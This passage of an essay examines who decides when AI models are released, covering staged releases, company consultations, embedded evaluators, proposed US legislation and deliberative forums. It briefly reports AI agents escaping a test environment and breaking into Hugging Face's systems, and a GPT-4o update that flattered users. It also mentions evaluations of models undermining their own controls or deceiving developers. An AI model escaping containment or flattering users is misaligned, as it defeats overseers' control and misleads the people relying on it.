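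By November OpenAI had more evidence. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of texts by different versions of the model. According to OpenAI's announcement of the full release, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91, so the last increase in size added much less credibility than the one before. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, found that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Of all the releases with a public record, this one comes closest to using each stage to learn something relevant to the next.

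But OpenAI was losing control of the timetable. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, is the fullest study of the episode and draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. It describes how staged release depends on coordination with other researchers. An undergraduate reproduced GPT-2, another group trained a model specifically to write fake news, and free computing power helped others copy OpenAI's work. Two researchers at Brown University published a full-sized copy in August, about ten weeks before OpenAI released the original in November. By then, withholding GPT-2 would have protected the public very little.

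Shevlane also describes four ways of thinking about society's role in such decisions. In the first, society benefits from scientists' knowledge. In the second, it determines what impact a technology has. In the third, it is a threat to science, which makes researchers want to manage the public's perception of AI. Society itself makes decisions only in the fourth. In 2019 the public could try the smaller versions of GPT-2 and read about the dispute, so it was mostly a beneficiary.

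His interviews are good evidence of how specialists reasoned, but they cannot show what anyone else wanted from OpenAI. He deliberately does not address who should govern AI research.

### ChatGPT, 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" and said it wanted to learn from users' feedback. Several people who built it told *MIT Technology Review* in March 2023 that its popularity had surprised them. One of them, Jan Leike, said that on standard tests ChatGPT was not much more capable than models the company already offered to software developers.

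The rules that came later depend mainly on what a model can do. A review based on dangerous capabilities would probably have found little new in ChatGPT. The change was that anyone could use it for free by typing into a box. Schools had to adapt more to that change than to many later improvements in capability.

Even OpenAI's board, which had a formal duty to put humanity's interests ahead of investors', may not have had a say in the release of ChatGPT. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Toner had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, so she was a party to a bitter dispute.

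Public institutions could respond only after the launch. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision in May. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there. The service returned about four weeks later with more information about privacy and a check on users' ages. The Italian order is an early example of a public authority changing the conditions of a release, but it was based on privacy law, not on whether Italians were ready for chatbots.

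### GPT-4o, 2025

The public's most visible reversal of a release decision came after OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users had become attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner and protested online, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of its qualities.

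OpenAI removed GPT-4o without asking users, then used their reaction as evidence. It listened to paying customers, who could cancel their subscriptions, and did not bring the model back for free users. The protest also couldn't represent people who used no chatbot at all.

An earlier episode with the same model shows a danger in relying on users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's review, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update partly because users in a trial had liked it. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other influences that had kept flattery in check.

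Users' preferences may also conflict with their own interests. Later in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him. A lawsuit's allegations are not findings, but families like this one had a stake in whether GPT-4o stayed available, and they played no part in the protest that restored it.

Users' earlier protests only delayed the removal of GPT-4o. In January 2026, OpenAI said that just 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and in February it removed it from ChatGPT after about two weeks' notice. Some users protested again, without success.

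### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, based on its own tests of the model's hacking ability. The rules then in force left the decision on risk to its executives. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to approve only in special cases. The Trust's power to request an outside review took effect on 29 April, after the first partners had received the model.

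Anthropic's caution probably matched what most people wanted, at least in the United States, where large majorities tell pollsters that developers should prove their systems safe before release. That is some evidence of substantive representation. But the company did not have to find out what the public thought, and nobody outside it could have made it reconsider a decision to release the model to everyone.

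The release of Claude Fable 5 in June involved more outsiders. Government and private testers examined its safeguards beforehand, and an order from the US Commerce Department then led Anthropic to switch it off. This time an elected government overruled the developer, but ordinary people had no more influence than before. Users could not argue for the model's return or for a longer suspension. An objection during the weeks of testing would have disrupted far fewer people than the recall did.

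### Comparing the cases

| Release | Who decided | Main evidence | Outsiders with a known role | What the public could do | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Early judgement, then studies of successive versions | Research partners | Try the smaller versions | Full release after nine months |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | OpenAI, reportedly without telling its board | Experience with similar models | No known public body | Use it, or complain later | School bans, and new privacy terms after Italy's order |
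| Return of GPT-4o, 2025 | OpenAI | Users' reactions | Protesting users | Protest or cancel a subscription | Subscribers kept the model until February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic | Tests of hacking ability | About 50 partners, as recipients | Very little | A safeguarded model went on general release in June |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Anthropic, then the US Commerce Department | Long tests of its safeguards | Government and private testers | Use it until the recall | Return after the government lifted its controls |

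The public record shows what companies did much more clearly than why they did it. Companies publish the reasons they are willing to defend, but mostly keep minutes, sales forecasts and internal arguments private. Altman's posts and the speed of the decision don't establish whether OpenAI restored GPT-4o because it cared about distressed users, feared cancellations, or both.

These cases are also famous because they were unusual. Withholding a language model was strange in 2019, and customers rarely grieve over a product change. Most releases are updates that hardly anyone outside the industry notices. Famous cases therefore include a larger share of reversals than releases in general, and may make outside pressure seem to work more often than it does.

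Decisions to wait are even harder to find. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that it had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anyone who studied only launches would have missed these delays. For a fairer test, companies would have to log every release decision, including postponements, and let independent researchers pick cases at random.

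### What the companies say about their authority

Some of the people making these decisions accept that they lack a mandate. On CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Sam Altman of OpenAI. "No one," Amodei said. "Honestly, no one." He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and people making such decisions, and gave this as a reason for regulating AI.

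In April 2026, Altman committed OpenAI to a principle he called democratization. It means giving everyone access to AI and ensuring that key decisions "are made via democratic processes and with egalitarian principles", not by AI companies alone. He also expected that OpenAI would sometimes have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed about a month later. In it, OpenAI kept control of the test for deployment and made outside advice optional, although this was the document most likely to turn the principle into a procedure for releases. A company cannot create a democratic process on its own, and OpenAI has asked governments to create one. But in the meantime it could limit its own authority, for instance by promising not to release a model if a public testing institute objects. Companies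 have also run projects to collect the public's views, but collecting views is different from letting the public decide.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies have gone further in giving access to outside experts. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the heads of several AI companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like access".

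Outside evaluators had previously tested models mainly shortly before release, through the same kind of interface that customers use. But GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that many risks depend on how a developer uses and supervises its models internally. An evaluator who works in the developer's offices can inspect monitoring systems, read internal documents and question staff.

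Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but couldn't publish all the relevant information, because some of it was commercially sensitive or would help criminals. For independent evaluation, it started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic gave six METR employees access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

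METR's first report from inside Anthropic, published in November, was about the speed of AI progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews and examined data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. The work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, and they took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

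A legislature deciding how much time society has to adapt needs to know this, and could not have learned it reliably from released products. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about material they cannot see. That is better than trusting only the company's judgement.

OpenAI's programme began in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The agreement allows Apollo to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work.

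The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show how much control the company keeps:

- OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends, and decides whether they get any further access they ask for.
- The work lasts six weeks. It covers a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions.
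- Transluce cannot publish results about models that remain internal.
- The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full version, and Transluce can take disagreements to it.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which of its requests the company refused. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most important restriction for release decisions. If Transluce finds a problem in a model that OpenAI has not yet released, it can tell the board's committee but not the public. The public would learn of the problem only after the release, too late to influence the decision.

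Critics compared the programme with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

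More than 100 researchers and others had anticipated some of these problems in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators with full editorial control and no significant commercial ties to AI companies. They also wanted several evaluation organisations at each company, so that readers could see where the evaluators disagreed. GovAI recommended continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every three months, a much higher standard than a six-week pilot.

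Better access would still leave evaluators without a vote on releases. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Evaluators also have no mandate from the public. Companies invite them for their technical skill, and they study questions such as whether a model deceives its developers, not whether people want it. They can make it harder for a company to mislead the public about a model's safety, which is valuable, but somebody else has to decide how safe a model must be before it is released.

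### The case for elected governments

Elected governments have the best claim to authorisation among the bodies that might decide on a release. Voters can remove them, and courts can review what they do. A government also acts for people who never use AI, whom a company's customer research misses. It can compel companies to hand over evidence instead of negotiating for it, and it can bind them all to the same rules, so a cautious company doesn't lose customers to a careless one.

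AI companies accept much of this argument. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to strengthen public institutions so they can evaluate models before release. In a separate statement, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States and supported four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

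Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of which was law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
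- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

If a regulator has the power to block releases, developers can release a model unless the regulator acts, whereas a requirement for approval makes them wait until it agrees. An understaffed regulator will tend to let dangerous models through under the first system and delay harmless ones under the second. Approval is therefore easier to justify for a small number of very capable models than for every chatbot.

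One objection is that companies may capture the regulator. It would depend on the industry for information and probably for staff, and companies have strong reasons to influence the politicians who oversee it. Political groups with money from Anthropic and from OpenAI's president have already taken opposite sides in a congressional primary. OpenAI's support for bills on auditors might be sincere, but it also lets the company help shape the rules for those who will check its work. The present arrangement has the same problem, since companies choose their own evaluators and set their own limits. A regulator with public funding, its own testers and restrictions on staff moving to industry jobs would be harder to influence.

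Governments may also be too slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so at that pace it would release three more models during those 18 months. Once a regulator exists, deadlines could limit delay. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless officials ask for more information or challenge the deal in court. A similar rule for AI would keep a regulator from blocking a model by failing to answer, but it would work only if the regulator had enough experts to finish its tests in time.

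The most serious objection is political misuse. An official who can block a dangerous model can also block one whose developer has offended the president, or approve a friend's model too easily. The June order showed that the US government can act within three days, which answers the complaint about slowness but makes political misuse more worrying. The order came as a letter to the company, with no public hearing beforehand, and all three proposals would put the new regulator in the department that sent it. Congress could reduce the danger by writing the grounds for blocking a model into law, requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, making orders expire unless the regulator renews them, and giving developers a quick appeal to a court. Some of the reasons might have to stay secret, because a detailed account of what a model can do could help attackers.

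Elections also give the public little control over decisions about AI, because few Americans vote on the issue. People in other countries mostly use models from American companies but cannot vote in American elections. The June order was meant to exclude all foreign nationals, and the US government is not accountable to them.

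## Consultation by AI developers: who was asked and what changed

Since 2023, AI developers have asked thousands of people outside their companies how models should behave or where the models go wrong. Whether this gives the public a voice in release decisions depends on who took part and what their answers could change.

### The ladder of participation

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) is the usual standard for judging how much power participants have. Arnstein had advised the US government on involving residents in plans for poor city neighbourhoods. She complained that officials often held meetings and then did what they had already intended to do.

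Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two (manipulation and therapy), officials only try to win people over or correct their attitudes. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), citizens hear about a plan, give their opinions or get a few seats on a committee, but officials can ignore them. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

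Three levels of public involvement are enough to describe AI release decisions. A developer informs the public when it publishes its plans, consults when it asks for opinions and then decides for itself, and shares power when outsiders can change or block the decision.

The ladder does not measure whether participants resemble the public. A committee of the founder's friends with a veto over releases would be near the top, above a perfectly representative survey, which would only be consultation. A higher rung is also not always better, since few people would want a public vote on how to fix a security flaw.

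### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly with a constitution, a written list of principles. A model produces two answers to a prompt, another model picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes answers like it more likely. Anthropic's employees wrote the original list, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked members of the public to write a constitution.

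For the *Collective Constitutional AI* experiment, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in a trial without this filter had been confused and had written off-topic statements. The filter improved the answers but excluded many of the people least prepared for AI.

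Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 each. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything that this kind of training could not put into practice, which left about a quarter of the statements.

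Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, one almost twice as large as the other. To find statements that both groups liked, the researchers calculated a score called group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 76% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each.

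The legal article *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) finds the approach promising but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The formula is stricter than majority rule because a large minority that votes together can block a statement, but it gives small minorities little protection. If a religious minority makes up 5% of each group and rejects a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores about 0.90.

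The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that". About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored as follows:

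| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 ± 9 points | 8 ± 9 points |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 ± 9 points | 22 ± 9 points |

The last two rows use the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. A 22-point lead means people would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, but *Collective Constitutional AI*, the account on Anthropic's website, reports no significant difference.

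The model with the public's constitution showed less bias than the other model on all nine social characteristics tested, including disability. It was also more likely to answer some controversial factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused.

These results show that a developer can train a usable model on rules from the public, but they do not show how faithfully the model follows those rules. The researchers had no direct test of this, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow particular principles. Anthropic also used the same training prompts for both models and later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of the prompts.

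The effect on Anthropic's products was small. In March 2024, the company said it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026, it replaced the constitution's list of principles with a long prose document, after asking outside experts to comment on it. The experiment was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because the participants wrote a whole constitution and Anthropic decided which part of it to use.

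### OpenAI's grants and the Model Spec

In May 2023, OpenAI announced Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting the public's views. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI chose the winners and said the experiments were not meant to be binding, at least for now. The questions it suggested were about AI behaviour, such as how a chatbot should present disputed views.

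One team had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about the values a model should draw on when, for example, a Christian girl asks for advice about an abortion. Participants then judged which values were wiser. Several teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, which is a reason to consult more than once. OpenAI set up a team in January 2024 to build public input into its models, but the grant programme gave neither the grant-holders nor their participants any authority over the models.

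OpenAI next sought public input on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had led to some changes but did not yet reflect a broad range of views.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each looked at five to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained the ranking. OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Model Spec. It then had an AI model rank the same responses by applying the Spec.

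Participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the Spec itself matches public opinion, because the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences. OpenAI had also chosen the prompts.

To turn the disagreements into proposals, a researcher read the participants' reasons and suggested new rules, while an AI system separately looked for changes that would bring the Spec closer to their rankings. OpenAI's staff then weighed the proposals against its safety policy, its product plans and risks that participants had not considered. They adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The staff did not ask the participants whether the proposals expressed what they had meant.

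OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, gives examples of what OpenAI changed and what it did not. One change clarified that the models may write political content for a broad audience about any politician, party or campaign, provided the content does not manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. OpenAI did not adopt two popular proposals, to allow erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular groups. The number of adopted changes would be a poor measure of the public's influence, because a clarification may leave a model's behaviour unchanged.

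OpenAI was probably right not to allow tailored political content. Participants compared answers to one prompt at a time and had no particular reason to think about millions of targeted messages before an election. OpenAI was acting as a trustee for the public, though the public had not appointed it.

The proposal on erotica was more like a release decision, since it would give a new feature to only some users. OpenAI said it agreed in principle but needed better safeguards. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but despite public support, the feature did not arrive that month.

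OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this kind of public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how people use AI and how it behaves. Ranking sample answers can inform decisions about AI's behaviour, but it gives participants no control over that behaviour or over how people use AI.

### Public red-teaming

Companies also invite outsiders to look for faults in their models, a practice called red-teaming. The largest early public event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, with White House support. Over three days, 2,244 people tested models from eight companies in more than 17,000 conversations. The 21 challenges included getting a model to give false information.

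Most participants had chosen to attend a hacker conference, although community groups also brought students. The organisers set the challenges, and the companies decided what to do about the faults. At a smaller event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, participants looked for faults and discussed how residents might use AI. Events like these can improve public preparedness even if they don't change the model, because participants see for themselves how it fails.

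Developers also recruit experts to test models privately before release. More than 50 experts tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI selected them and acknowledged that its choices favoured people with ties to English-speaking Western countries. The experts could influence the safeguards and the launch date through their findings, but they had no vote on the launch. OpenAI stated in its report on the tests that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans to deploy the model.

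People who test models without an invitation have even less standing. Looking for faults may break a company's terms of service, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued.

### Expert advisory councils

An advisory council lets a few outsiders advise a company over a longer period, but the company usually chooses the members and can dissolve the council. In March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outside experts on AI ethics. It closed the council nine days later, after more than 2,000 employees objected to one member's views on transgender people and immigration.

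OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, announced in October 2025, also has eight members, including specialists in psychology, psychiatry and technology. OpenAI asks for their advice on matters such as how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress but says it remains responsible for its decisions, an arrangement Arnstein would probably have called placation.

Advisers can have some power even without a veto. In 2022, the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon announced a plan to develop them anyway, and nine board members publicly resigned. The company then paused the project, apparently because of the resignations. This kind of pressure requires advisers who are well known and willing to leave, and they can apply it only once.

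### How participation works in practice

Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other specialists for *Going public*, a study of public participation in commercial AI labs. Their interviewees thought that involving the public would help make AI beneficial to society but described many obstacles. Participation was expensive, different teams tried it separately, and companies had no incentive to be open about it. Interviewees also worried about exploiting participants. As a result, companies took a piecemeal approach that gave participants no power over decisions. Twelve interviews are enough to identify obstacles like these but not to show how common they are.

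Participation looks different outside the large AI companies. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 projects, mostly in public, civic and humanitarian settings, and recorded the stage or stages at which people took part in each.

| Stage | Projects | Share of all projects |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
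| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Only a quarter of the projects involved people in deployment, and even fewer involved them in model training and development. The true share across all AI projects is probably lower, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German, so the map misses many projects elsewhere.

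*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes two reviews of academic work. In the first, Delgado and colleagues found that most participation happened late, after developers had made the main design decisions. In the second, Corbett and colleagues applied Arnstein's ladder to recent projects and found that most informed or consulted people without sharing power.

### Participation without power

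Consultation can make a decision look more legitimate without giving the people consulted any influence over it. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing". Elmqvist and colleagues explain that Sloane's team distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and argues that current practices often exploit communities instead of empowering them. For example, someone who finds a fault in a chatbot does useful work for its developer and may get nothing in return.

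Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, offer an explanation for why this keeps happening even when officials mean well. Institutions record participation in categories they have set in advance, such as the number of meetings or comments on a system's accuracy. Suggestions that fit these categories enter the record, but a demand not to use the system at all often does not. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap". They studied 22 documents about three uses of technology by American public bodies:

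- **Allegheny County, Pennsylvania,** uses an algorithm to score the risk that a child is being mistreated. The county reported six meetings about the project, but the participants it named were mainly officials, service providers and advocacy groups. No document recorded the participation of families whom the algorithm scores.
- **Detroit's** police obtained facial recognition software in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Residents later told the council that the technology was racially biased, but the council voted in 2020 to extend the contract.
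- **Oakland, California,** requires its council to consider advice from a citizens' privacy commission before approving surveillance technology, and to find that the benefits outweigh the costs. Even there, a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents from the commission, whose nine volunteers had no full-time staff.

Three cases chosen to illustrate a theory cannot show how common the trap is. In the Detroit case, the campaigners lost, but they may not have spoken for most residents. The council was elected, and one member defended the technology by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool.

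Something similar happened in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic reports that the moderators removed a statement that people with a criminal record should not have access to AI. The statement concerned who should get the product, which is part of a release decision. A participant could also have written that Anthropic should not release the model at all, but no principle beginning "Choose the response that" could have put that into effect. The format limited the public to questions about the model's behaviour, even if nobody intended to exclude questions about release.

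### Consulting on a model with no fixed use

Allegheny County could have listed the families its algorithm would score, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no such list, because the same model may help a nurse, a novelist and a fraudster. The people interviewed by Groves and colleagues also said that the lack of a clear context made participation harder. A developer has to know in advance whom the model will affect to consult a particular group, and consulting everybody produces general principles that most people support, such as honesty.

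Elmqvist and colleagues think no community process can overcome the barriers of money and scale in training the largest models. They focus on systems adapted from those models for a particular purpose. They also describe a similar proposal by Suresh and colleagues for an intermediate layer between a general model and its users. For instance, a group of hospitals might work with nurses and patients on a medical version.

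This would make consultation more manageable, but it might come too late to affect the release decision. The hospitals could begin consulting only once they had access to the general model, and by then the developer might have released it to everyone else.

### Replies and remedies

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that more participation is the wrong goal, because participation takes a lot of time and money and a society can be democratic without everyone taking part in every decision. He would rather improve the democratic quality of existing public institutions. This is a good argument for letting elected governments set the rules on releases, but it gives a company little guidance until those rules exist.

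A company could point out that a sample of 1,000 people has no mandate from the public either. That is a reason not to treat their votes as binding on everyone, but it doesn't justify ignoring them, because a good sample can still show what other people would object to. Juries of citizens chosen by lot and given time to learn about the issue would be better placed to make difficult trade-offs.

Cost is a weaker objection to consultation than it seems. Elmqvist and colleagues point to a project that built translation systems for more than 30 African languages with help from contributors who had no formal training. A company that spends billions of dollars on a model can afford to consult people about it, though doing so before every small update would waste time.

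Pandey and Saxena found four conditions behind Oakland's partial success, and a government could adapt them to the release of especially powerful models:

- The law gives someone the right to refuse, before any consultation begins.
- The body that reviews the proposal is independent of the organisation that wants to go ahead.
- That organisation has to show that the benefits outweigh the costs, so objectors do not have to prove harm.
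- Reviews continue every year after approval.

A company could improve its own consultations without waiting for a law. It could publish every proposal with its reasons for accepting or rejecting it, and ask participants whether the final wording reflects what they meant. It could record demands to delay or cancel a release, even if the consultation was meant to cover something else. These steps would make consultation more honest, but the company would still make all the decisions.

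### From model behaviour to release

Anthropic and OpenAI did not ask the public whether or when to release a model in any of their large consultations. Developers have found it easier to ask how models should behave, since they can change a rule and still launch on schedule. If they asked about release and the public wanted a delay, they might lose months of sales.

In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, let users of the social network X vote on the company's next open model. They could choose between one comparable to o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and one that would run on a phone. About 128,000 people voted, and slightly more than half preferred the model comparable to o3-mini. The voters were X users who saw the post and chose to answer, and the poll did not include an option to keep the weights private.

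OpenAI went further in consulting stakeholders about Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. In March 2024, it described the model publicly but gave access only to a few partners. It said that small trials and conversations with people in government, media, entertainment and civil society would inform its decision on whether and how to release the model widely. It also encouraged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. A year later, it had still not released the model widely.

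Outsiders cannot tell whether the conversations, the trials or commercial reasons held Voice Engine back, and OpenAI kept the final decision. But the case shows that a developer can consult people about a release while it can still delay it. It is also much clearer whom to ask when the release involves a single, easily understood capability. In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI could similarly have asked the participants who had just judged political and sexual content whether it should release a model that produces such content, and to whom.

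## Deliberative forums: what citizens conclude after learning and discussion

Most people who answer polls or company consultations about AI do so within minutes, often on questions they have never thought about. A deliberative forum gives a smaller group time to learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their views. Governments have used such forums widely. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* cites an OECD count of almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to abortion. Since 2023, companies, governments and charities have also held forums on AI.

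### How a deliberative poll works

Mini-publics take several forms. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot usually meet over several weekends, then write recommendations together and vote on them. A deliberative poll is shorter and ends with a private questionnaire, so nobody has to give in to the rest of the room. The political scientist James Fishkin, who now directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, developed the method. It usually has six steps:

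1. A polling firm invites a random or representative sample of the population, then balances those who accept by age, sex, education and similar characteristics.
2. Participants answer a first survey.
3. They receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks these for accuracy and balance.
4. They discuss the proposals in groups of about ten and agree on questions for experts.
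5. Experts who disagree with each other answer these questions in front of everyone.
6. Participants answer the first survey's questions again.

A control group answers the surveys before and after a forum but doesn't take part in the discussion. Without one, organisers could mistake the effect of a week's news for the effect of the forum. In a 2023 forum, American participants rated a proposal to let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. Their average rating fell by 0.97 points on a ten-point scale, but the control group's also fell, by 0.37. The forum therefore lowered the rating by about 0.60 points.

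A deliberative poll estimates what the public would think if everyone had the same chance as the participants to learn about an issue and discuss it, which may be quite different from what the public thinks now. If 500 people approve of a new AI system after a weekend of briefings, the result is poor evidence that the country is ready for it, because millions of others have not been briefed.

### Who accepts the invitation

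Random invitations don't guarantee a representative group, because people choose whether to accept. Suppose a government invites 10,000 randomly chosen adults to join an assembly on AI. Of these, 3,000 are enthusiastic about AI and 7,000 are not. If 12% of the enthusiasts and 2% of the others accept, the government gets 360 enthusiasts and 140 others. Enthusiasts make up 30% of the people invited but 72% of the volunteers.

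Balancing the volunteers by age, sex and education will not correct this unless enthusiasm is strongly correlated with those characteristics. A retired teacher who gives up three weekends to discuss AI may be much more enthusiastic about it than most retired teachers. The government could ask about enthusiasm on the reply form and then pick 30 enthusiasts and 70 others. But the 140 unenthusiastic people who accepted may still differ from the 6,860 who did not, perhaps by having more free time or more trust in the government.

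A high acceptance rate limits the distortion. If 80% of the unenthusiastic people accepted, enthusiasts would make up at most 35% of the volunteers, even if all of them accepted, but few forums come close to that rate.

### Gene technology in Denmark and Britain

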